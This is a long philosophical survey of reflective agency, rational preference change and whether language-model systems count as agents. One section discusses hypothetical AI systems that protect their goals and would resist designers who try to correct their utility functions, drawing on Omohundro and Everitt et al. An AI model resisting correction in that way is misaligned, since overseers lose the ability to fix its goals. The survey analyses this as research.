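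Taylor complicates the distinction between evaluating a desire and revising it by arguing that people partly shape their motives when they put them into words. If someone persuades the man that his problem is only one of cholesterol, his shame may disappear, and his wish to stop eating cake becomes a different kind of wish. The new description may be mistaken, since he may be deceiving himself about what bothers him, but his evaluation has still changed the desire without a separate effort to alter it. The unwilling addict's craving is different because it has a physical cause that redescribing it does not remove.

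### Velleman's search for the agent

The unwilling addict is one reason Velleman thinks the causal theory leaves the agent out. *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) gives another example, in which a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The man's replies grow sharper until the two part in anger, and he later realises that he had unconsciously resolved to end the friendship. His motives explain what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not he.

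Velleman thinks that in full-blooded action, the agent intervenes between his motives and his behaviour by considering which motive gives him better reason to act. Velleman doesn't believe in a separate self that does this, so he looks for a mental state that could play the same role. The agent must be unable to step back from this state and reject it, because the agent is the one who does the stepping back. Velleman therefore chooses the desire to act in accordance with reasons. An agent who asks whether to let this desire move him is asking for a reason, so he is already acting on the desire.

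The desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its strength to whichever motive has the better reasons behind it. Suppose Larry's wish to stay at home has a strength of five and his wish to go to the dentist a strength of four. If he sees that going to the dentist is the better choice, and this desire has a strength of two, the total for going becomes six and he goes.

The desire in this example can be understood in two ways, and neither version seems able both to settle the choice and to be present in every agent. If it is only a desire to act for some reason or other, then plausibly no one could lose it and still deliberate, but it wouldn't favour the dentist, because comfort is also a reason. If it is a desire to act for the *best* reason, it would favour the dentist, but people can lose it. Someone who is exhausted or in despair may know what would be best, not care, and still get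 up to make tea.

Velleman (2014), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, makes the broader claim that nobody could act for a reason unless action had a constitutive aim, meaning something that counts as success for any action simply because it is an action. If that aim is to do what makes sense to oneself, it is demanding, because a creature must understand itself to some degree before its behaviour can fit that understanding.

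Other philosophers doubt that the causal theory's missing ingredient is reflection. McAdam, in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, notes that Velleman and Bratman both treat the missing agent as a problem about deliberation and reflection, and argues that the problem can be read another way. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the causal theory as philosophers usually understand it, and proposes that we look for the agent's place in the world she inhabits instead of among the workings of her mind. If the causal theory leaves out the agent even when a rat presses a lever, adding a desire to act for reasons won't fix the theory.

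### Bratman's policies

Bratman agrees with Velleman that the causal theory doesn't explain self-government, but he explains it by people's policies about which desires to treat as giving them reasons, rather than by a motive that nobody could reject. Someone might have a policy of never counting the wish to get even as a reason to act. The wish may still arise when a colleague insults her, but she gives it no weight in deciding what to say.

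According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks that such policies can represent the agent's own point of view partly because they support her identity over time. An isolated second-order desire might soon disappear. The agent can also re-examine and change her policies.

A policy can persist after it has lost its purpose. A man who grew up poor may refuse to treat his own comfort as a reason for spending money long after he has become rich and begun to think the refusal silly. The policy has organised his life for forty years, but it no longer clearly represents where he stands. Persistence alone doesn't give a policy authority, so Bratman also requires the agent to be reasonably content with it. In any case, his account is about self-government, and a creature can pursue food for years without governing which of its desires count as reasons.

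### Korsgaard's reflective endorsement

Korsgaard's argument comes closest to making reflection part of action itself. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from people's ability to notice their own impulses. Once Larry notices that he wants to insult a rival, he no longer simply acts on the desire but has to decide whether it gives him a reason. The strength of the desire can't settle this, because it is part of what he is asking about. He needs a principle for endorsing or rejecting the action. Korsgaard thinks these principles come from the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or someone's friend, and ultimately from valuing themselves as human beings.

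Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, calls this an authorship view of agency, on which an action is someone's own only if her mind is organised in the right way. Korsgaard contrasts an agent who acts on a desire with a mere place where a desire has its effects. The contrast is attractive, but it is less clear that a creature must reflect to count as an agent in this sense. Korsgaard's problem of whether to endorse a desire arises only for a creature that can step back from its desires. A rat that never notices its wish for pellets doesn't have to decide whether to endorse it. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard allows that other animals act, with instincts playing the role that principles play in people.

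Human cases are harder for Korsgaard's view. Berdini argues that people with what philosophers call disorders of agency are still agents. She concludes that Korsgaard's standards are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for such cases, and recommends treating agency as a matter of degree. Korsgaard can describe the behaviour of someone at odds with themselves as defective action, but that description still counts the behaviour as action.

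### Excellent agency and agency in general

Mele similarly defends the causal theory by arguing that it was never meant to explain action at its most refined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the unwilling addict does take part in what he does, but in a defective way. On Mele's view, a human agent is simply a human being who acts.

This reply is persuasive about the addict. He chooses a dealer, counts out the money and changes his route when he sees the police, and it would be strange to say that nobody did these things. The reply is less conclusive about the man who quarrels with his friend. He certainly raised his voice, but it is unclear whether he intentionally ended the friendship, because he didn't know that he was trying to. But that doubt is about which descriptions his behaviour was intentional under, and we can settle it without appealing to reflective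 endorsement.

Mele's point applies to most of the arguments in this debate. An account of how a person acts at her best can explain what is missing when she acts against her own judgement, so it may be worth adding to the causal theory. But even if action at its best includes reflection, it doesn't follow that all action does.

### Children, animals and people who never ask

A two-year-old who drags a chair to the kitchen counter to reach a biscuit almost certainly has no view about whether she should want biscuits. According to Tomasello, children start to regulate their own thinking at three or four. Even that need not include judging their desires. If evaluating one's desires were constitutively necessary for intentional agency, the two-year-old would not be acting when she drags the chair.

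A defender might look for signs of second-order volitions in animals, such as self-control. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported what looks like an example in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972). Pigeons chose two seconds' access to grain immediately over four seconds' access after a four-second delay. But if they could choose far enough in advance, they tended to pick an option that would later offer only the larger amount, seemingly to protect themselves against temptation.

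The discounting formula used for human choices about money, *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), gives a simpler explanation. Let *k* be 1 per second and *A* be the seconds of access to grain.

| When the pigeon chooses | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| When the smaller reward is available | 2 / 1 = 2 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| Ten seconds earlier | 2 / 11 ≈ 0.18 | 4 / 15 ≈ 0.27 |

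Ten seconds ahead, the pigeon values the larger reward more, so it picks the option that leads there. It doesn't need to foresee its temptation or disapprove of it. Similarly, a child who pushes away a plate of sweets may want to resist her desire for them, or she may want something else more. Conflict between first-order desires can produce much of the behaviour we associate with reflection, as Frankfurt's wanton addict shows.

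A requirement that agents actually examine their aims would exclude many ordinary adults for most of their lives. Suppose Gus became a barber because his father was one and has never asked whether cutting hair is a good way to spend a life. He still plans his week, trains his assistants and refuses to overcharge. Frankfurt doesn't require deliberate self-examination, and he points out that some people who want to be kind are spontaneously moved by kindness. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction to say most people have a worked-out conception of the good life.

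As with imagining alternatives, a defender of this requirement could ask only for the *capacity* to examine one's desires. Gus has that capacity, because if his daughter told him she didn't want the shop, he could start to question his own desires. The two-year-old and the rat lack it, but the usual reasons for excluding them (that they aren't autonomous, responsible or persons) aren't about whether they act.

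### What reflection adds

Reflection contributes most clearly to autonomy, meaning governing one's own life. A person who can reject a desire for a reason, and sometimes stop acting on it, has a kind of control that the wanton lacks. But the right arrangement of desires is not sufficient for autonomy. Watson suggests that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have exactly the will they want to have. He acknowledges that this is a problem for his own theory as well as Frankfurt's, since conditioning can produce values as easily as desires. How a person came to have her higher-order attitudes seems to matter, and perhaps also whether she could question them if she learned where they came from.

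Being responsible for an action doesn't always require success in controlling one's desires. Frankfurt holds that someone can be morally responsible for an action even if his will was not free. The willing addict would take the drug even if he wanted to resist the craving, but he also takes it because he wants the craving to move him, so he may be responsible for taking it. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* adds the case of a superstitious teacher who misses his class because a black cat is asleep above the door and he struggles with his fear but fails to overcome it. Most people would blame him, even though he wants to be rid of the fear. They would not blame him if scientists had used a device in his brain to make him want to stay where he was.

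Second-order volitions may not be enough for responsibility either. The philosopher P. F. Strawson tied responsibility to the capacity for ordinary adult relationships, with their gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. As Watson points out, Frankfurt puts no limit on what a person's second-order volitions may be about. A man could therefore have a second-order volition that ruthlessness govern everything he does, yet be incapable of such relationships.

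Frankfurt was trying to explain personhood, and here too the ability to revise one's desires matters less than one might expect. The unwilling addict is a person because he cares which desire moves him, even though he can't change the outcome. Taylor sets a higher standard, arguing that without strong evaluation nobody could be a friend, a lover or a confidant. This is too strict about friendship, since a four-year-old can be a friend, but it is plausible about the friends people would ask for advice on how to live.

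## Can it be rational to change one's own final preferences?

People sometimes stop wanting what they once wanted for its own sake. A woman who lived for her work may find at fifty that she would rather paint, although she has learned nothing new about either. Philosophers disagree about whether such a change can have good reasons or only causes.

Standard decision theory gives an agent no obvious reason to change its final preferences. The theory represents what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and recommends the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. It requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't limit their content. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, point out that the theory treats an agent's fundamental preferences as fixed and doesn't explain their origin. They compare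 this with David Hume's view that it is not an error of reason to prefer the destruction of the world to scratching one's finger.

### A maximiser that refuses to change

Suppose a machine's only final preference is for as many trees as possible. An engineer offers to alter it so that it wants only statues. The machine expects to produce 100 trees and no statues if it keeps its preference, and 100 statues and no trees if it accepts the change.

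| Choice | Trees | Statues | Value by the preference for trees | Value by the preference for statues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the preference | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Change it | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Change it in return for 150 trees | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

The machine has to choose now, when it wants trees, so it refuses. It would later be equally glad whether the engineer had altered its preference or left it alone, so it can't use later approval to decide.

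If the engineer offers to plant 150 trees in return for the change, the machine accepts. It would accept any number over 100, provided that its later self could not cut the trees down to make room for statues. Its reason is purely instrumental, because it has considered what it would gain by losing the preference but not whether trees are worth wanting. Similarly, someone offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat has a reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true.

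The machine picks sites, replaces saplings that die and turns down offers that would leave it with fewer trees. If agency required revising one's final preferences on their merits, this ideal maximiser would not be an agent at all, even though it does exactly what decision theory recommends, and that is hard to accept. A more modest claim is that the machine has intentional agency but not rational agency. Yet it can assess many of its desires. For example, it stops wanting a fertiliser if it learns that the fertiliser kills saplings. Anyone who thinks that rational agency requires assessing final preferences too has to explain what reason there could be to revise one, other than an incentive to do so.

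### Learning what one already values

Many apparent changes of preference are only changes of means. For instance, Larry wants to arrive early, so he switches from the bus to the train when he hears about roadworks. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that we can explain changes of taste in general without supposing that fundamental preferences change. For example, someone who has always wanted to look distinguished may give up shoulder pads because they no longer have that effect.

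This explanation is plausible for fashion, but to make it fit every case, we would have to invent a hidden, constant want whenever someone's preferences seem to change. Dietrich and List add that if all changes came from learning, people would need to have assigned some probability in advance to every possibility that later mattered to them, and their choices over time would have to be consistent. But a man struggling with alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. *A model of non-informational preference change* therefore allows experiences to change preferences without conveying information.

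Information can also change a preference without justifying the change. Suppose a woman who loves parties learns from a letter that her brother has died, and never enjoys a party again. The letter contains no information about parties. Larry's news about the roadworks is different because, together with his wish to arrive early, it gives him a reason to prefer the train.

Someone can also be wrong about what he wants for its own sake. A law student may think he has always wanted to be a lawyer, then realise after his father's death that he only wanted to please his father. If he then leaves the law, he has corrected a belief about his preferences, but his final preferences may not have changed.

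### Why a goal-directed system might protect its goals

The tree-planting machine's refusal illustrates Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals, whatever those goals are. A system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it, so a change of goal usually looks like a loss by its present standard. In his example, a system that loves books would try hard to avoid becoming one that enjoys burning them. He allowed for exceptions. For instance, a system might give itself a taste for costly revenge if knowing about it would deter an opponent from attacking. This is like accepting the 150 trees, because the system changes its goal to serve the one it already has.

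The argument doesn't apply to changes in how a system pursues its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, predicts that autonomous systems will want to redesign themselves completely so that they use their resources better. To do this safely, a system would need a precise model of its own design and of its utility function. So even a system that never revises its final preferences may need a detailed self-model to protect them.

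Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. Suppose the program gets one point for each win and expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its current function. If it replaces the function, it will no longer care which moves it makes and will win none.

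| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to choose its later moves | Score for keeping | Score for changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its altered policy | 60 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because, like AIXI with the pill, it doesn't foresee the effect on its later choices, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. It maximises

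E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

where *u*₁ is its original utility function, *hₖ* is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and γ is a number below one that gives later steps less weight. The average takes into account how altered versions of the agent would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy maximises this sum, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by *u*₁, in any situation its own choices lead to. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties in any way they like.

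The theorem has restrictive assumptions. The agent must know what each alteration would do, and nobody else can alter it. What it observes can't depend directly on its alterations, which excludes the offer of 150 trees, since the engineer plants them only if the machine changes. The agent's utility can't depend on its alterations either, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares what its own preferences are. The theorem also doesn't rule out a chess program tampering with the board to make it report wins.

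The realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function because its designers built it to. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that such an agent does well by that function. They show what follows from judging by present preferences, but not that judging in some other way would be irrational. The obvious alternative is to judge by later preferences. The hedonistic agent illustrates a danger in doing so, since its best plan is always to acquire preferences that anything would satisfy.

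Protecting a goal is also a drawback if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. If they designed that function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent would try to stop learning, because any later change would be a loss by its present function. Designers could avoid this resistance to learning by keeping the aim fixed and making the agent uncertain about how to meet it. A gardening robot that aims to please its owner would benefit from learning that she prefers roses to tulips, because this helps it achieve the aim it already has.

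### Preferences about preferences

The machine refuses to change partly because it cares only about trees. An agent that also cared about its own preferences might have a reason to accept. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows for this because preferences in it can rank propositions of any kind. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, so a smoker can rank it below "I prefer abstaining to smoking" even while he would rather smoke. Jeffrey discussed such cases in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), soon after Frankfurt based his account of persons on second-order desires.

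Suppose Larry wants the admiration of people he dislikes, for its own sake, and expects it to be worth 100 units of utility to him. A pill would remove the desire, and he would then stop seeking their admiration and get none. If he cares about nothing else, he should refuse the pill. But if being free of the desire is itself worth 120 units to him now, he should take it, even if nobody pays him to. He would be giving up one final preference to satisfy another, his preference not to have it.

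Even a maximiser can have a reason to revise a final preference, if its utility function assigns value to its own preferences as well as to the rest of the world. However, this view is open to Watson's objection to Frankfurt, because the agent has not examined the preference that gives it a reason to reject the other one.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested in 2006 that people facing a decision that will change them should consult their higher-order preferences. But the decision may change those too. A woman who wants to remain someone who prefers travel to family life may have a child and then be glad that she has become someone who prefers family life. Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion doesn't settle which of these higher-order preferences she should follow.

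### Changing which reasons count

Dietrich and List explain preference change in another way. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what the agent wants at the time. A fixed weighing relation ranks combinations of properties, and the agent compares options only by their salient properties. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither.

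| Salient properties | Sweet, unhealthy cake | Unsweet, healthy cake | Preferred cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Sweet | Neither | The sweet one |
| Health | Neither | Healthy | The healthy one |
| Both | Sweet | Healthy | The healthy one |
| None | Neither | Neither | No preference |

A person who has had gallstones may stop caring about rich food and start choosing what is healthy. She may have known all along which cakes were healthy, but she did not care about that before.

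Dietrich and List prove that preferences fit this model exactly when they meet two conditions. The agent must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties. And the agent's preference between two options must stay the same if further properties become salient that neither option has. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient on their own. As Schwarz notes, applied decision theory already treats options as combinations of properties. Dietrich and List's model also allows the agent's attention to those properties to change.

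Such a change can fit the model without being rational. An advertisement that makes sweetness salient changes someone's preference in the same way as an illness that makes health salient. To distinguish them, Dietrich and List turn to what they call substantive rationality, which concerns the content of preferences as well as their consistency. A substantive theory might include the requirement that people consider their health when choosing food. Someone who starts doing so has changed for the better according to that theory.

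It is also doubtful whether this change reaches a person's most basic preferences, because the weighing relation looks like a preference itself and stays the same throughout. If someone considered both properties and came to rank sweetness above health, that would be a deeper change, which the model doesn't explain.

### Choosing an experience that will change one's values

Unlike the tree-planting machine, people often don't know exactly what they would become. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that this is a problem for decision theory. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a first child is her main example of an experience that can be both. Someone deciding whether to have a child would normally imagine each life and compare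 them. According to Paul, she can't do this reliably, or assign a utility to life as a parent, because she doesn't know what that life would be like for her or what she would care about afterwards. Paul proposes that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what such a life would be like and who she would become.

Paul's challenge is weaker if people can learn about such experiences from others. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that we can estimate the value of an experience from what other people report, even if we can't imagine how it feels. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli pointed out in 2018 that the unknown part of a decision may be too small to matter. Suppose a woman deciding whether to emigrate gives a weight of 0.3 to how her new life would feel, which she can't predict, and 0.7 to things she can, such as her salary. The predictable things score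 0.8 for going and 0.2 for staying. Even if the unpredictable part entirely favours staying, going still scores higher, with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 against 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44.

These replies deal better with ignorance about the outcome than with a change in values. Even if the woman could predict her new life perfectly, she might find that she dislikes the thought of it now but would love it once her values had changed. The machine faces the same conflict, and more information would not remove it.

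### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes settling such conflicts by treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. He recommends that she choose by a weighted average of their utilities.

The tree-planting machine could use Pettigrew's method, giving its present self a weight of 0.4 and its future self 0.6, ignoring its past, and counting only the future self that would exist under each option. If it keeps its preference, both selves want trees, and the total is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 100. If it changes, the total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60, so it should still refuse. But if it would make 200 statues after the change, the total is 0.6 × 200 = 120, and it should accept, even though it gains no trees. On his account, then, an agent's reason to change a final preference need not come from its present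 preferences.

The calculation assumes that a statue is worth as much to the later self as a tree is to the present one. Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2020 that ordinary utility functions provide no common scale for such comparisons. He thinks an agent should follow its present utilities. The result also depends on the weights, on which Pettigrew places few strict limits. If future selves always counted heavily, the method would encourage people to become easy to please, as the hedonistic agent does. To reduce this risk, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that share more of one's present memories and values. He also gives some weight to past selves, because a person may owe something to her earlier sacrifices.

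Even if the machine is later glad of its choice, that doesn't prove it chose well. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem in 2019 about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it by her own standards. But if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of it only because it changed them. Pettigrew responds with a test based on his weighted average, so that the result doesn't depend only on the new values.

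Pettigrew's method gives the later preference weight because the agent will have it, just as a fair vote counts everyone's wishes. It still doesn't assess whether statues are more worth wanting than trees.

### Aspiring to a value one doesn't yet have

Agnes Callard's account is closer to revising a preference on its merits. Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018) quotes her main example, a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music more than she does. The student can give the value of the music as her reason, but she doesn't yet see much of that value. She could give an easy grade as her reason instead, but that would be a reason to pass the class, not to love music. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that such a student acts on a special kind of reason she calls proleptic. The student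 knows that her appreciation falls short and feels the need to improve it.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, defends this against a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If the student's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, the change is not her own doing. Callard replies that the student's efforts can depend on the new value instead. They make sense in light of the value she is trying to acquire, much as the first lines of a drawing make sense in light of the finished picture.

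*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, argues that these students are not believable because they have no actual desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Real music students usually enjoy some of what they hear and expect to enjoy more. In that case their reasons are ordinary, and much of what Callard calls aspiration is learning what one already values.

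The objection works less well when the person isn't seeking enjoyment. A man might marry a woman with a small son and try to love the boy, though he doesn't yet. He may not expect this to make him happier, but he thinks that the boy deserves to be loved and that his own lack of feeling is a fault. The tree-planting machine can't find fault with its preference in this way, because its utility function is the only standard it has.

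Whether the stepfather is doing something that no maximiser could do depends on whether a final preference can be mistaken. If some things are worth caring about regardless of what anyone wants, he can revise his preferences for the same sort of reason that he corrects a false belief. The machine then lacks an ability he has, even though it never fails by its own standard. Otherwise, he is acting on a present preference about what kind of stepfather to be, which Jeffrey's theory already accounts for.

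## Which AI systems count as agents under these criteria?

The tree-planting machine is easy to assess because a single utility function contains all its preferences. Existing AI systems are harder to assess, and with a language model it isn't even obvious what we should assess.

### What is the candidate?

Suppose two companies use the same language model to negotiate over a shipment of timber, one as the buyer and the other as the seller. The agent on the buyer's side might be the trained network, which is a fixed set of numbers and the rules for calculating with them. It might be this one conversation, or the character the network presents in it, a cautious buyer with a limited budget. Or it might be the whole system, including the notes it keeps and the software that lets it send offers.

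The network is a poor candidate for the agent. If it were the agent, it would be trying both to raise and to lower the price of the same timber. Running the network also doesn't change it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They find it hard to say what "the system" is in GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. It could be the text the model is working on, the operations that transform this text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

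List argues that a phone can't acquire free will by running an app, because free will would belong to the whole choice-making system that the phone implements, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. By the same reasoning, the hardware isn't the agent, but this doesn't settle how much the whole system includes.

A conversation is a better candidate for agency than the network, since it has a goal and a record that affects what comes next. But a negotiation can outlast a conversation. If the software starts a new conversation each morning and supplies the notes from the day before, the buyer carries on bargaining. The character can also continue from one conversation to the next, but one line of new instructions could turn the cautious buyer into a reckless one.

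These candidates differ in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and his colleagues built in 2023. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) reports that all the inhabitants run on ChatGPT, but each starts with its own short description. John Lin is a patient pharmacist, and his son Eddy is an outgoing musician. Each bot stores a record of what it does and what happens to it, and the software retrieves relevant parts of this record before the bot acts. When Sam first meets Latoya, their conversation goes into his record and affects how he treats her the next time they meet. The bots share a network but have different plans and histories. A combination of network, character and memory therefore pursues each plan in Smallville, which makes the language-model agent the best candidate.

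The buyer's boundaries can still be vague. If the company replaces the network with a newer one but keeps the notes, we may not know whether this is still the same buyer. This matters if we want to hold it to last week's promise, but not if we only want to know whether it is acting now.

What counts as evidence also depends on whether the candidate agent is the network or one of the language-model agents running on it. List discusses the objection that a language model can't have beliefs because it gives inconsistent answers to different users. If a buyer and a seller run on the same network, and the buyer values the timber at $500 while the seller values it at $700, this is evidence that the network has no stable belief about the timber. But the buyer and seller could each have beliefs and disagree, as two people can. The objection would be stronger against the buyer if its valuation changed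 whenever someone reworded the question.

### Accounts that set a threshold

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply the enactive conditions that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. In their view, a language model lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity neither produces nor directly affects it. It lacks normativity because doing badly doesn't put it in danger of falling apart, and because people chose the measure of error that its training reduces. Whether it meets the condition of interactional asymmetry is less clear. A bare model only responds to prompts, but developers can add memory, planning, self-criticism, tools and other models to work with. These additions let a system change the conditions under which it produces its next output, so it is more plausibly the source of what it does.

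This verdict dates from 2024, with a journal version in 2025, and some of the evidence for it is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. But some coding assistants run tests, read the errors and try again without being asked. They could answer that a failed test is another prompt, but Larry also notices many of his mistakes only when something goes wrong. The rest of their verdict doesn't depend on performance. Even a much better coding assistant would not produce or repair itself, and failure would not harm it.

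A system might come closer to meeting the conditions if it had to pay for its own operation. For example, a trading program might rent its servers with its profits and stop running if it lost too much money. Some outcomes would then threaten its existence, whatever an observer thought of them. The program still wouldn't make its own components, but the enactive definition also allows self-sustaining networks of habits, so it would be less clear whether the program counts as an agent.

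Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Its answers have the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from purposeful writing, but they deny that it has purposes of its own. They accept that this verdict depends on their theory of what a mind is. On a computational theory, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast is drawing an inference from internal representations. A language model can do that too, so they find it difficult to deny that such systems are agents if the computational theory is assumed.

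van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also set a threshold, but they designed it so that a machine could pass. On their account, what an agent does always depends on its surroundings, its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual) and its adaptive repertoire (the ways in which it can act, which may grow). Its actions change all of these in turn. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open any object it finds.

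The bots in Smallville meet these conditions within the simulation. When one of them organised a Valentine's party, the bots that accepted her invitation changed their plans for the day. But the bots sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, and they could do nothing outside their simulated world. By contrast, Coscientist, a chemistry system from the same year, could plan experiments and run them on real laboratory equipment. It had four modules for searching the web, reading documentation, running code and controlling the equipment, but it could not add to them, and its memory reset after each experiment. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language-model systems were not yet agents, but that combining these two designs might produce one.

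They expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out. A coding assistant that keeps notes from one job to the next and saves the scripts it writes for reuse has an individual history and a growing repertoire. Such a system already qualifies unless the requirement to form new goals excludes it. It is unclear how demanding this requirement is. A bot that decides to go to a party may only be acting on the friendliness in its initial description, and an assistant that decides to tidy a messy file may only be following an instruction to write good code. If goals like these count as new, the assistant meets the requirement. If a new goal must not serve an old one, it is doubtful that even the monkey meets it, because the monkey may be cracking things open only to find food.

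These two accounts also disagree about living things. Barandiaran and Almendros treat the bacterium as the model case of an agent, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because their reactions seem to depend on the kind of organism rather than on individual learning. Improvements in AI won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what agency is.

List's conditions are for free will, which requires more than agency. The system must be an intentional agent, have alternatives, and control its actions through its intentional states, meaning that these states make the difference to what it does. Suppose a coding assistant represents a failing test as the problem to solve and edits a file because of this. The representation made the difference if the assistant would not have edited the file without it, and with it would still have edited the file in slightly different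 circumstances, such as if the file had another name.

List thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents, but he doesn't say whether any current system has free will. In 2025, Frank Martela applied the same conditions and argued that agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense.

List thinks we should attribute free will to a system only if explaining its behaviour in terms of choices is clearly better than explaining it without them. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because we can describe it as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. But nobody could write out that rule for every position, and the obvious short way to state it is that the computer picks the move with the highest score. List mentions this objection in a footnote. He also says that a system could qualify if it were too complex to explain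 in any other way in practice. By that standard, later and more complex language-model agents are more likely to qualify than earlier ones, but a strong chess engine may qualify too.

### Accounts that admit degrees

Other philosophers and computer scientists give a system a profile instead of a verdict. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: seeking out certain states in many situations and, at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their predicted outcomes.
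- Autonomy: becoming active without someone else's intervention and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without another's help.
- Planning: making decisions that depend on one another to reach a goal, or predicting far ahead.
- Intentionality: acting for reasons, which on his account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

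Dung attributes minimal goal-directedness to a chess engine, because we can predict its moves better if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. A reinforcement-learning agent that plays video games also has some autonomy, since it keeps acting without prompts, and some capacity for planning, since it is trained to give up a reward now for a larger one later. A language model without tools lacks both autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and produces only text, which a person must then act on.

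If developers give the model tools, its efficacy rises although its network stays the same. This makes sense if the candidate for agency is the language-model agent, but it raises doubt about whether efficacy is a dimension of agency at all. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency in this respect. It seems more accurate to say that they have fewer opportunities to exercise their agency, like someone whose hands are tied.

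On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A language model with tools therefore has more agency than the same model without them. It may be impossible to rank a video-game agent against a coding assistant, since the game agent can keep going without prompts but affects only a virtual world, while the coding assistant changes real files but waits for someone to give it a task. The account still requires an agent to pursue some goal, so a robot that moves completely at random is not an agent.

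Chai and Railton list seven capacities that are supposed to work together: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. An agent represents its options, predicts the result of each, chooses one, and revises its expectations if the actual result differs. An image classifier may represent a great deal, but it only sorts what it receives, so people don't usually call it an agent.

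Chai and Railton's discussion of AlphaZero shows why autonomy needs to be divided further. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. It became more independent in how it learned to win, but it could not choose whether to aim at winning. In the July 2026 version, Chai and Railton also describe language models' ability to answer "What if?" questions as still relatively shallow.

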